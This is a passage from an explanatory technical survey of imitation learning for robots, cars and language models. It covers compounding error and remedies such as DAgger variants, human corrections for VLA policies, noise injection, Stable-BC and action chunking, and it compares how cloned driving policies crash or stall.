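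HG-DAgger has no performance theorem because DAgger's proof needs expert labels on every state the learner visits, including those where nobody would have intervened, and HG-DAgger doesn't collect them all. In particular, the moments just before a takeover have no labels. If a supervisor reacts only once the car is half a meter off center, the data show how to return from half a meter but not what the policy should have done at 20 centimeters, where the mistake began. The method also depends on a supervisor who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some very fast systems.

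### Letting the system request help

A supervisor who has to decide when to take over must watch constantly, which becomes impractical when one person supervises several robots. Other variants use software to determine when to call the expert.

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho developed for autonomous driving, predicts whether the learner's action will differ substantially from the expert's, and gives the expert control if so. Kelly and colleagues say that methods of this kind keep strong theoretical guarantees while needing fewer labels. But any such guarantee depends on the predictor, and a predictor trained on past runs may miss a disagreement in the unfamiliar states where the learner goes wrong.

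Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that the size of a disagreement is a poor measure of risk. A robot hand moving through empty space can deviate a lot from the expert's path without harm, but a tiny deviation can ruin a grasp. Their method calls for help when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel if several policies, trained on different random samples of the data, give widely varying actions there. It counts as risky if a separately trained model estimates a low chance of completing the task. The risk test catches familiar bottlenecks, such as the moment before a peg enters its hole.

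The user states how often the system may call. If the budget is 1% of time steps, each threshold goes at the level that only 1% of previously visited states exceeded. The robot regains control only after the estimated risk has fallen below a stricter threshold and its proposed actions agree with the supervisor's, which avoids rapid switching. Switching matters because Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

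C · (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L the time lost in changing over and I the average number of actions per takeover. If L is large, one long intervention costs less than several short ones.

In one study, ten people each did a concentration task while supervising three simulated robots that inserted pegs. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58%. With help still available after training, robots completed every run of the peg task and of a physical cable-routing task. That result measures the robot and its supervisor together, so it is weaker evidence about the policy alone. The budget also limits only how often the system calls for help, not how many mistakes it makes. As in HG-DAgger, the policy trains only on the supervisor's own actions, so states in which the system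 didn't call for help get no labels.

### Corrections for large robot policies

Most recent work of this kind starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Researchers fine-tune it on demonstrations of a task, let it try the task, and have people take over when it fails. The main practical question is whether an hour of corrections improves the model more than another hour of demonstrations.

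The cleanest comparison of DAgger with extra expert data comes from *DreamVLA* (2026). It trained a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, using either three rounds of DAgger or 800 successful expert runs, the same total as the three rounds. On one task, DAgger raised the success rate from 0% to 54%, while the extra expert data left it at 0%. On the other three, DAgger reached 18% against 0% for the expert data, 60% against 54%, and 69% against 57%. Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so the difference between 60% and 54% could easily be chance. The corrections helped most on the tasks where the cloned policy had failed completely.

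Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, found that more demonstrations eventually stopped helping a real two-armed robot fold clothes. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours to 84% with 120, but was 82% with 160. In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. They conclude that the remaining failures happened in states that demonstrations don't contain. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different models. The corrections started from a model trained on ten sub-tasks at once, which succeeded 58% of the time, not from the model that had leveled off at 84%.

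Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, compared corrections with demonstrations at equal numbers of episodes, using a robot with two five-fingered hands. Corrections did better on all four tasks where a takeover was possible. The success rate for passing a marker from one hand to the other rose from 10% after 200 demonstrations to 65% with 50 corrections added and 70% with 100. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the increase from 65% to 70% is one extra success.

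Corrections take longer to collect than the same number of demonstrations, however, because someone has to watch the robot and wait for it to fail. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours of labor and 100 corrections take 3.9 hours. By that estimate, the 100 corrections in the marker task took about as much labor as 195 more demonstrations would have.

Their takeover procedure partly makes up for the missing labels in HG-DAgger. The system stores the last five seconds of robot states, so the operator can send the robot back to a point before the error grew. The operator then matches the robot's hand position and gradually takes control within two seconds. Without this handover, the first recorded motion would often be the operator's fingers snapping into place, and the policy would learn that as part of the recovery. The procedure doesn't work for turning the marker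 within one hand, because moving the fingers back doesn't put the marker back.

Corrections don't always work better than demonstrations. In *DexHiL* (2026), a DAgger baseline reached 80% success at pulling out a tissue after three rounds, slightly above the 75% from offline data. On grasping a plush toy, it reached 20%, below the 35% from offline data. The paper's method, which gives corrections more weight in training and has people step in just before a failure, reached 95% and 65%. How a system collects and weights corrections can evidently matter as much as having them.

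One choice is whether to train on the corrections alone or on complete runs that include them. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested both on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Average progress through the two tasks started at 7%. Training on complete runs raised it to 51% after one round and 80% after two, while training on the corrections alone raised it to 47% and 70%. Progress came in stages because a policy that fails at the first fold never reaches the second, so the expert can't yet correct the mistakes it would make there. Longer tasks should therefore need more rounds.

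People can even collect something like corrections without running the robot. In *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person does the task with handheld grippers while the current policy predicts, from the same camera images, what it would do. Large disagreements mark places that need more data, and a headset shows the person the predicted path. On a cube-stacking task, HG-DAgger with a real robot still scored 3 points higher on task progress after three rounds. But each handheld round took a third less time, and after a fourth round the handheld method had overtaken HG-DAgger with less total collection time. In theoretical terms, the handheld method gives up DAgger's central idea, because the person chooses every action and the data still comes from states the person reaches. The policy's disagreement in those states is only a proxy for the trouble it would have when running by itself.

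Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and reward. In _π*0.6_, they trained a VLA to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. They also trained a second network to estimate how many steps remain until success. Actions that turn out better than this network predicted are marked "positive", as are all human corrections. The policy trains on all the data, including failures, with the mark as an extra input, and then runs with that input set to "positive".

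For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human takeovers. Hourly output fell after the first round and rose to about twice its original level after the second. On espresso and mixed laundry, the full method more than doubled hourly output and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone.

The corrections can't account for all of these gains. In a simpler laundry task without any takeovers, two rounds of 300 autonomous runs each raised output by 50%. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough in practice. A takeover disrupts the run, even skilled operators vary in quality, and a person who steps in to prevent a disaster doesn't teach the robot to work faster. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and reinforcement learning to refine the details. Zhu and colleagues did much the same. Their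 marker-passing policy went from 70% to 100% after 150 episodes of reinforcement learning, which took an estimated 1.2 hours of labor per 100 episodes.

### On-policy distillation of language models

Most of these costs come from using a person as the expert, and they largely disappear when the expert is another program. Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the offline version, the student learns from texts the teacher has written, which is behavioral cloning: the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher grades it, by computing how probable each token would have been as its own next choice. A common training objective is to minimize

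E_{y∼student} Σ_t [log π_student(y_t | y_{<t}) − log π_teacher(y_t | y_{<t})]

where y_t is token t of the student's text and y_{<t} is everything before it. The sum is large when the student favors tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. If the student makes an arithmetic slip in its third line, the teacher's grades for the fourth line take the slip into account, and the student can learn to notice and correct it. This is DAgger's idea with β at zero, except that the student usually trains on fresh texts in each round instead of an accumulated data set. A teacher can grade every token of a finished text in one pass, and a bad draft does no damage. Sriraman and colleagues' experiments with a noisy teacher, where such training clearly beat cloning at high noise, are an example of the benefit. But the grades are only as good as the teacher's predictions after text that it would never have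 written, so a weak student can cause covariate shift for the teacher as well.

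## Can drift be reduced without calling the expert back?

Pomerleau rejected the idea of having a driver swerve on purpose, partly because the network would learn the swerves along with the recoveries. A computer can avoid this problem by adding random noise to each of the expert's commands before it reaches the motors, while recording the command the expert gave. The recorded actions then include the recoveries but not the swerves. For example, if the expert holds the wheel straight and the noise turns the car to the right, the recorded action is "straight". When the expert then steers back toward the center, the recorded action is "steer left".

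### Choosing the noise

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, worked out how to choose the noise. (The name stands for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories.) Their aim is noise that resembles the trained policy's own errors, so that the noisy demonstrations pass through the states the policy will later reach. If the loss per decision is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss on the noisy demonstrations and its total loss on its own runs differ by at most

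T · √(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over runs, a measure of how much they differ. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the policy disagrees with a deterministic expert, because the policy's runs then include actions the expert would never take. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes D finite. This is a modest result, since the total loss can't exceed T anyway and the bound is only informative when D is below 2.

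The difficulty is that nobody knows the policy's errors until it has been trained on the data. DART therefore alternates between recording and training:

1. Record some demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Compare the policy's actions with the expert's, and give the noise the same covariance as the differences. If the steering errors are typically three times as large as the throttle errors, the steering noise will be too.
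4. Scale the noise up or down to match a guess at the final policy's total error, and repeat.

In simulated walking and running tasks with a program as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger. On Humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the policy less often. During data collection, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert, which could mean many falls on a real robot.

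Four people then taught a Toyota robot to clear a path through a cluttered cupboard to a mustard bottle. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. Policies trained with DART succeeded in 79% of trials, compared with 49% for plain cloning. Doubling the noise variance reduced success to 72%, possibly because stronger noise made demonstrating harder for people. The theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert acts, which is safer to assume of a program than of a person. Laskey and colleagues expect no benefit from noise if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

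### Why unshaped noise can be enough

A later analysis by Zhang and colleagues supports a simpler method, which adds noise of the same size in every action direction during a single round of data collection, without using a trained policy to guide the noise.

The toy machine from the discussion of exponential growth, x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t, shows why this can work. The expert always kept x at zero, so the dangerous rule u = 0.2x had no training error. Suppose random sideways pushes with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturb every step, and the expert still applies no sideways action because the machine recovers on its own. The recorded values of x then have a standard deviation of about 0.023. This gives the dangerous rule a typical error of 0.0046, so training will push its slope toward zero.

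More generally, the noise enters the system through the actions, just as a policy's errors do. It therefore spreads the recorded states most in the directions where action errors grow most, so the training data are most informative in those directions. The data don't have to cover every direction, because errors hardly grow in directions the noise hardly reaches.

The theorem requires smooth dynamics, smooth policies and a stable closed loop under the expert. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and the noise scale σ is not too large, the squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the run, is at most of order

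T · E / σ²

where E is the clone's squared error summed over a demonstration. This holds even if the system is unstable when left alone. In that case, as the exponential lower bound showed, no method can guarantee good results from undisturbed recordings.

The other half of the demonstrations should be free of noise because, when the dynamics are curved, random pushes don't cancel out and the noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path. A policy trained only on noisy runs can then have an error that depends on the noise level, however well it fits the data. The labels should also record the commands the expert intended, without the added noise. In a test on HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed commands produced a very poor policy at a noise level that improved the policy when the labels were the intended commands.

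In these experiments, a single round of unshaped noise did about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable on Humanoid. Laskey and colleagues had found that unshaped noise performed poorly and led to unsafe policies, but they fixed its variance at 1 in every task, so its size may have been the problem. Zhang and colleagues caution that unshaped noise may not suit highly dexterous work, where a small push can ruin a demonstration.

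### Training a policy to return to the data

If nobody can disturb the expert, one option is to change the training objective. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) penalizes policies that would move away from the demonstrated states after a small deviation.

Suppose a system changes according to dx/dt = −x + u, so that it returns to zero when left alone. If the policy has learned u = ax near the demonstrations, a deviation changes at the rate (a − 1)x. It shrinks if a is below 1 and grows if a is above 1. With several dimensions, a matrix A takes the place of a − 1. It combines the slopes of the dynamics and the policy at a recorded state, and small deviations there shrink if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Stable-BC minimizes, summed over the recorded states,

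‖u − π(s)‖² + λ · Σ max(0, Re σ_i)

where u is the expert's action, the σ_i are the eigenvalues of A, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is zero when every eigenvalue is safe.

Computing A requires a model of the dynamics, so the lower bound based on two machines with identical recordings doesn't apply. But often there is a model of how the robot moves and none of how its surroundings will respond. For such cases, a second version of Stable-BC penalizes only instability in the robot's own state and strong reactions to changes in the surroundings.

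Both versions have to balance stability against doing the task. A robot that holds still can be perfectly stable, and an air-hockey robot that ignores the puck can't drift because of it, but neither does its job. The guarantees are also limited. The analysis is a linear approximation around each recorded state, and even if every A is stable, deviations can grow as A changes along the path. In the version without a model of the surroundings, the paper's bound on the robot's deviation grows exponentially with time unless the policy nearly ignores them.

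The experiments are more encouraging. A simulated quadrotor flying among seven obstacles needed fewer demonstrations to reach high success rates with Stable-BC than with DART or plain cloning, although only Stable-BC had a model of the aircraft. For a test on a real arm, Mehta and colleagues collected about two and a half minutes of simplified air hockey from each of ten people. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data, the arm made more consecutive hits using Stable-BC than using plain cloning. With all ten people's data combined, 1,200 seconds in total, both methods hit equally well. The penalty seems to compensate for missing data.

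### Carrying out several actions before looking again

Action chunking is far more common than any of these methods, and nearly every large robot policy now uses it. The policy predicts the next several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before taking another. At 20 actions a second, a robot that executes chunks of ten takes only two observations a second. The popularity of chunking is puzzling because the robot can't correct its mistakes between observations, and control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback.

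Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of reacting less often in terms of stability. If the system would damp deviations by itself but the clone's reactions make them grow, reacting less often gives them time to shrink.

In the toy machine, the clone with the rule u = 0.2x makes a deviation grow by 10% per step. Suppose it plans several actions at once, based on a wrong prediction that the deviation will shrink by 10% per step under its control. Starting from a deviation x, it plans the actions 0.2x, 0.18x, 0.162x and so on. After a chunk of ℓ actions, the deviation is 0.9^ℓ · (1 + 2ℓ/9) times its original size.

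| Actions per chunk | Change over one chunk | A deviation of 0.01 after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 5 | × 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 10 | × 1.12 | 0.020 |
| 20 | × 0.66 | 0.0029 |
| 30 | × 0.33 | 0.0011 |

With chunks of 13 or more actions, deviations shrink from one chunk to the next. The clone still reacts wrongly, but the machine damps the effect before the clone reacts again.

The general condition is that the number of executed actions satisfies

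ℓ > log(K) / log(1/ρ)

where ρ is the factor by which the system shrinks deviations at each step when left alone, and K is a polynomial in the stability constant C and the policy's steepness L_π. The required length grows only with the logarithm of K, so moderate chunks can be enough. If the condition holds, the total squared deviation over a run is at most a constant times the clone's squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on T. The policy must also plan its chunks as if it were controlling some stable system, although its idea of the dynamics can be wrong, as it was in the toy example.

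Predicting a long chunk but executing only the first action doesn't satisfy the condition. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which an arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. The demonstrations came from a trained, deterministic policy that used only the current state. Executing slightly longer chunks improved success considerably, but predicting longer chunks had little lasting effect. On HalfCheetah, where no position controller stabilizes the body, chunking severely hurt performance, consistent with the theory.

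### Fixed sequences or old observations?

A robot that executes a chunk commits to a sequence of actions and acts on an observation that gets older with every step. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects using delayed policies. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, like an ordinary cloned policy, but bases it on the observation from k steps earlier.

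In theory, the delay alone can reduce compounding. Their analysis assumes deterministic dynamics in which a difference in the state or the action changes the next state by at most its own size. The policy's action can likewise change by no more than the state does. If a clone is off course by d, its action may be off by another d, and the next state by 2d. Repeating this gives the lower bound: on some task, a clone with an average error of at most ε at each step loses an amount of order

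2^T · ε

If the robot instead looks only every k steps, the original deviation of d persists and each of the k actions may add another d. The total is (k + 1)d after k steps, so over a whole run the loss is at most of order

(k + 1)^{T/k} · ε

This assumes that the policy's error is at most ε on average at every position in the chunk. The same upper bound holds for a policy with a delay of k, which doesn't require the robot to commit to a sequence. For 100 decisions, 2^T is about 10^30, while the factor is about 26 billion with k = 10 and 2,601 with k = 50. These factors are far smaller than 2^T, but still too large to guarantee anything in practice.

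This result is compatible with the horizon-free guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, who assume that deviations shrink between observations. If deviations persist without shrinking, longer chunks slow the growth but may not stop it. In Goyal's measurements, most states neither clearly damped nor clearly amplified an error over 24 steps, which is closer to the second case. Lazzati and colleagues note that the growth is much milder for an arm that moves almost exactly to each commanded position, about T²ε for single actions and T²ε/k for chunks or delays.

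They then compared policies on Tool Hang and on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task. They used the best chunk lengths and delays for each benchmark.

| How the policy acts | Success, Libero-90 | Success, Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Single action from the latest observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
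| Random delay at every step | 93.6% | 71.8% |
| Average of predictions with different delays | 92.7% | 42.2% |

The delayed policy did better than chunking on Libero-90 but achieved only about half of chunking's improvement on Tool Hang. To explain the difference, Lazzati and colleagues describe a chunking policy as an implicit *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose combined result is often better than that of any single one. During training, the network learns to predict the same action from the current observation, the previous one, and so on. Executing chunks uses each of these predictors in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one.

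Choosing the delay at random at every step tests this idea, because it uses all the predictors but breaks up the planned sequence. Random delays recovered most of the performance that the fixed delay had lost on Tool Hang. They also matched or exceeded chunking on three tasks with a real arm, including putting a carrot in a bowl.

The ensemble account is less convincing for the last row of the table. Ensembles usually work by averaging out their members' errors, and averaging improved predictions on held-out data from the Robomimic tasks, which include Tool Hang. Yet on Tool Hang itself, only single actions gave a worse result than averaging. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomness itself is critical, but they don't explain why. Combining several separately trained chunking policies raised success on Tool Hang to 87.6%, which shows that ensembles help but not that chunking works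 because it resembles an ensemble.

Committing to a sequence did matter at high control rates of 50 to 60 decisions a second, where delayed policies couldn't match chunking. Treating each group of five actions as a single action improved the delayed policies significantly. People adjust visually guided movements only about two to ten times a second, so at these rates a single human decision covers several recorded actions.

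### Demonstrators with a memory

Old observations might also help with timing. In the Libero-90 demonstrations, Lazzati and colleagues could predict a person's action best from an observation ten steps, or half a second, earlier. In a drawer-opening task, people paused at the handle before pulling. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has waited, so an image from before the pause helps it judge when to move.

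Across the 90 tasks, how much chunking helped was barely related to how much old observations improved prediction. If the value of old observations were the whole explanation, chunking would have helped most where they improved prediction most. Lazzati and colleagues therefore conclude that lower compounding error accounts for part of the benefit.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, also from August 2026, gives the demonstrator's memory much more weight. In its main experiment, a simulated arm attaches a leg to a table. The demonstrations first came from a program that used only the current and previous states, which the learner could also see. Policies trained on 200 of these demonstrations did best executing one action at a time. The researchers then gave the program human-like habits, such as pausing for a hidden length of time, following a hidden plan and repeatedly trying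 to line up the leg. Policies trained on these new demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length, as did policies trained on human demonstrations. Human and memoryless experts differed in the same way on three other tasks.

The study also tried to reduce compounding, to see whether shorter chunks would then work best. Data set size made a large difference only for the smallest set, where clones of a memoryless expert did best with four actions per chunk. Three rounds of human-gated corrections had little effect on the best chunk length, and a test with noisy demonstrations was inconclusive. On this evidence, compounding error explains little of the benefit of long chunks unless demonstrations are few.

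But the best chunk length measures compounding only indirectly. Corrections could prevent many failures at every chunk length without changing which length works best. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why robots need long chunks than of how much drift remains.

If missing memory is the problem, a policy that sees more past frames shouldn't need chunks. When the table-leg policies received the last 16 or 20 frames instead of two, they did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, long-memory policies that executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six at a time.

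On a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, two frames and eight actions gave 75% success, and eight frames and two actions gave 90%. For sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, the rates were 80% and 85%, respectively. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the differences are three trials for the pill task and one for the paper task.

Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with long histories usually perform very poorly. The amount of data may explain the disagreement, because longer histories give the policy many more possible inputs to learn from, and Libero provides only 50 demonstrations per task. But even with 200 demonstrations of the table task generated by the program with human-like habits, long-memory policies did badly when they executed fewer than four actions.

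The training data may also explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a large benefit from chunking with an expert that had no memory. They trained on at most 100 demonstrations, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* points out that their expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. If the data contain only its successful runs, the recorded actions may depend on more than the current state.

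According to all three studies, how a robot uses its predictions matters, beyond any benefit from learning to predict several actions. All three also support the view that chunking can limit compounding error and can help a policy with a short memory imitate people. They differ on how much each effect contributes. Their experiments vary in the amount of data, the type of expert and how strongly the robot's controller damps errors, so the relative importance of the two effects probably depends on the task. A practical test is to vary the number of executed actions without retraining the policy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* found that choosing the best number could raise success rates by tens of percentage points.

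### Practice without new labels

A learner that can run in its environment can observe drift directly. In the three-state problem, the expert's recordings never contain s2, but the cloned policy spends about a tenth of its time there. Comparing the two sets of runs reveals this drift even though nobody has labeled s2. If the learner tries the other action in s2, it returns to s1 and its runs look more like the expert's, so training can reinforce that action.

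Swamy and colleagues describe this as *moment matching*. A moment is the average of some function of states and actions, such as the share of time a car spends off center. The learner looks for a policy that minimizes

max over f of (1/T) · (E_π[Σ f(s, a)] − E_π*[Σ f(s, a)])

where f ranges over a set of possible cost functions, and the sums cover all the steps of a run. If the set contains the true cost and the largest difference is ε, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about Tε. The bound is linear even on a cliff, because it doesn't involve the recovery cost u, and the expert doesn't have to answer any questions.

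This ε is harder to reduce than the error rate in cloning. Suppose a policy steps off the cliff at its first decision in 1% of runs and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Over 100 decisions, its error rate on the expert's states is 0.01%, but it spends about 1% of its time at the bottom. Its expected loss is about 1 under either bound, T² × 0.0001 for cloning and T × 0.01 here. The fall is just as harmful with practice, but the training objective now includes its consequences, so lowering the objective lowers the expected loss in proportion.

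*Adversarial imitation* implements this with two networks. The discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's runs from the expert's, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to make its runs harder to distinguish. Ho and Ermon published the best-known version, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in 2016. Swamy and colleagues count GAIL among the methods that match moments through practice, but describe its performance as brittle. The theorem assumes that training nearly solves the game between the two networks, but such training can be unstable.

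If a computer can measure success directly, the learner can practice to earn reward instead of to imitate the expert. Cloning first gives it a policy that sometimes succeeds, so there are successes to reinforce. Amin and colleagues' gains on the simpler laundry task came from this kind of practice. They didn't measure drift separately, so some of the improvement may have come from faster work rather than less drift.

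A similar distinction applies when training uses people's preferences instead of a measured reward, as it often does for language models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons as vulnerable to compounding errors, and methods in which the model produces new outputs during training as robust. A separately trained preference model can judge those new outputs, so people don't have to label each one. The classification rests on a theoretical argument and doesn't show how large the difference is in practice.

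In all of these methods, the learner has to practice, often for many runs, and make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. For a car near a cliff, that practice has to happen in a simulator. The recoveries the policy learns there will work on the road only if the simulated car responds much as the real one does.

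## When does drift end in a crash, and when in a stall?

A cloned policy that drifts off the expert's path may crash, recover, stop and never start again, or keep moving without getting anything done. The outcome depends on the machine as well as the policy's mistakes, because the same mistake can wreck one machine and leave another safely stopped.

### What decides the outcome

Whether drift ends in a crash or a stall depends mainly on four properties of the physical system: whether it damps or amplifies deviations, whether it can safely stand still, how long it has to correct a deviation, and whether any step is irreversible.

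| Machine | A small deviation without correction | Standing still | Time to correct | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m/s | Carries the car steadily sideways | Safe at the roadside, dangerous in a fast lane | A few seconds | A collision |
| Small drone among trees | Carries it toward a tree | Safe while it can hover | About three seconds between trees | Hitting a branch |
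| Arm over a table | Often persists, sometimes grows | Usually safe | Plenty in free space, little during contact | Dropping, spilling or crushing something |
| Walking robot | Grows quickly | Safe only in a balanced stance | About a second | A damaging fall |

A walking robot has the least time to correct drift because gravity tips it further once it leans. If its weight is centered 0.9 m above its ankles and nothing corrects it, a lean of 1° grows to about 14° in one second. Freezing the joints in mid-step doesn't stop the fall. An arm with a position controller has far more time because it holds its last pose if the policy stops sending new targets.

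For a car, speed largely decides whether drift ends in a crash or a stall. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 m/s every second, so it needs 29 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 7 m from 10 m/s. In the earlier steering example, the car pointed one degree off course with half a meter left before the line. If it braked then from 20 m/s without changing its heading, it would move half a meter sideways and stop on the line. From 10 m/s, it would move only 12 cm sideways.

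### Cars that crash and cars that stop

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) reported both outcomes in one cloned policy. They trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. It took in a top-down drawing of the road, the route and the surrounding traffic, and produced the car's path for the next two seconds.

They compared plain cloning with versions that also trained on synthetic disturbances. To create each disturbance, they took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60° and computed a smooth path back. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they added penalties for both when training the full model. They also dropped its imitation loss on a random half of the examples to give the penalties more influence.

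In simulation, every version could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights. They differed in harder situations, each tested in 20 variations. When the car started off center on the approach to a curve, the plain clone never recovered. Adding disturbances alone let it recover in the half of the runs with lower starting speeds, and the full model recovered in all 20. With a parked car in the way, every version except the full model collided about half the time, and the plain clone sometimes stopped behind the car and stayed there. The full model collided in 10% of these runs. Bansal and colleagues point out that the fastest approaches left too little time to steer around the parked car. The researchers built these scenarios to expose differences, so the percentages don't estimate how often such a car would crash on the road.

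Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, counted crashes and stalls separately. They cloned a driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator, using camera images and the car's own speed as input. A run ended when the car reached its goal, had a significant collision or ran out of time. These are the results for a town and weather that the training data did not include:

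| Traffic | Training data | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| None | 100 hours | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Moderate | 10 hours | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Moderate | 100 hours | 43% | 29% | 28% |

With ten times as much data, the car collided less but ran out of time far more often. Codevilla and colleagues blame the *inertia problem*. A driver stopped at a red light stays stationary in nearly every recorded moment that follows, so the network learns not to accelerate at low speed. Extra hours of similar driving strengthen this association without adding much variety. But on empty streets in the new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%.

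Surroundings also affected how runs ended. In dense traffic in the training town, 56% of runs with the 10-hour policy ended in a collision and only 1% in a timeout. Even the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, could change whether crashes or stalls were more common. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one pressed the throttle harder and hit more vehicles, while the other often stopped when there was no hazard and timed out more.

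Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image made it rely less on the speed input. On empty streets in the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90%, although some stalls remained. Reducing stalls can also cause crashes. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how a policy with less inertia applies more throttle, drives faster and is more likely to hit other cars. The paper adds the stall and collision rates together, which makes methods easier to rank but counts a car stuck on an empty street the same as a collision.

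### Why a stopped car stays stopped

Codevilla and colleagues explain inertia as a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone may never start braking. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car.

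De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the clones' input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, these clones predicted held-out demonstrations better than clones without the previous action but scored lower when they played. Their paper also reproduces a driving comparison by Wang and colleagues. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation).

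Their remedy is to test which inputs matter by changing what the policy sees. For example, switching the dashboard light on by hand and watching the driver would show that the driver ignores it. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then look for the best subset to keep, either by running the policy and measuring its reward or by asking the expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions. With n inputs there are 2^n subsets, so an efficient search matters.

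Spencer and colleagues regard the same failures as covariate shift that feedback makes worse. Under either name, the problem also affects robot arms. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists policies misled by irrelevant objects and policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, each case has so far needed either its own fix or the general but demanding remedy of asking the expert, as in DAgger.

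A car that repeats its last action stalls if it is already stopped, but can crash if it is moving because it keeps going. Bansal and colleagues warn of a network that stops for a stop sign only if its recent path shows the car already slowing down. Such a network would drive past the sign, so they hid the car's past path in half of the training examples.

### Training a car not to crash

A later Waymo study added an explicit penalty for danger. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and combined cloning with reinforcement learning in simulation. Their policy maximizes

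E_π[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] + λ · E_expert[log π(a|s)]

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and λ the weight on imitation. The reward was negative when the car came within a meter of another vehicle or the road edge, and zero otherwise. It didn't penalize slow driving.

The table shows failures (collisions or leaving the road) in simulated ten-second segments. All methods trained on the 10% of segments that a separate model scored as most dangerous. Adversarial imitation here means MGAIL, a relative of GAIL that also trains in simulation. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's distance.

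| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 55% fewer failures than plain cloning. (The paper's headline figure of 38% compares it with adversarial imitation.) The combination also covered less distance, so part of the gain may come from more hesitant driving. But hesitation alone isn't safe, since the policy trained only on reward covered the least distance and had the most failures across all segments. In one example, it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

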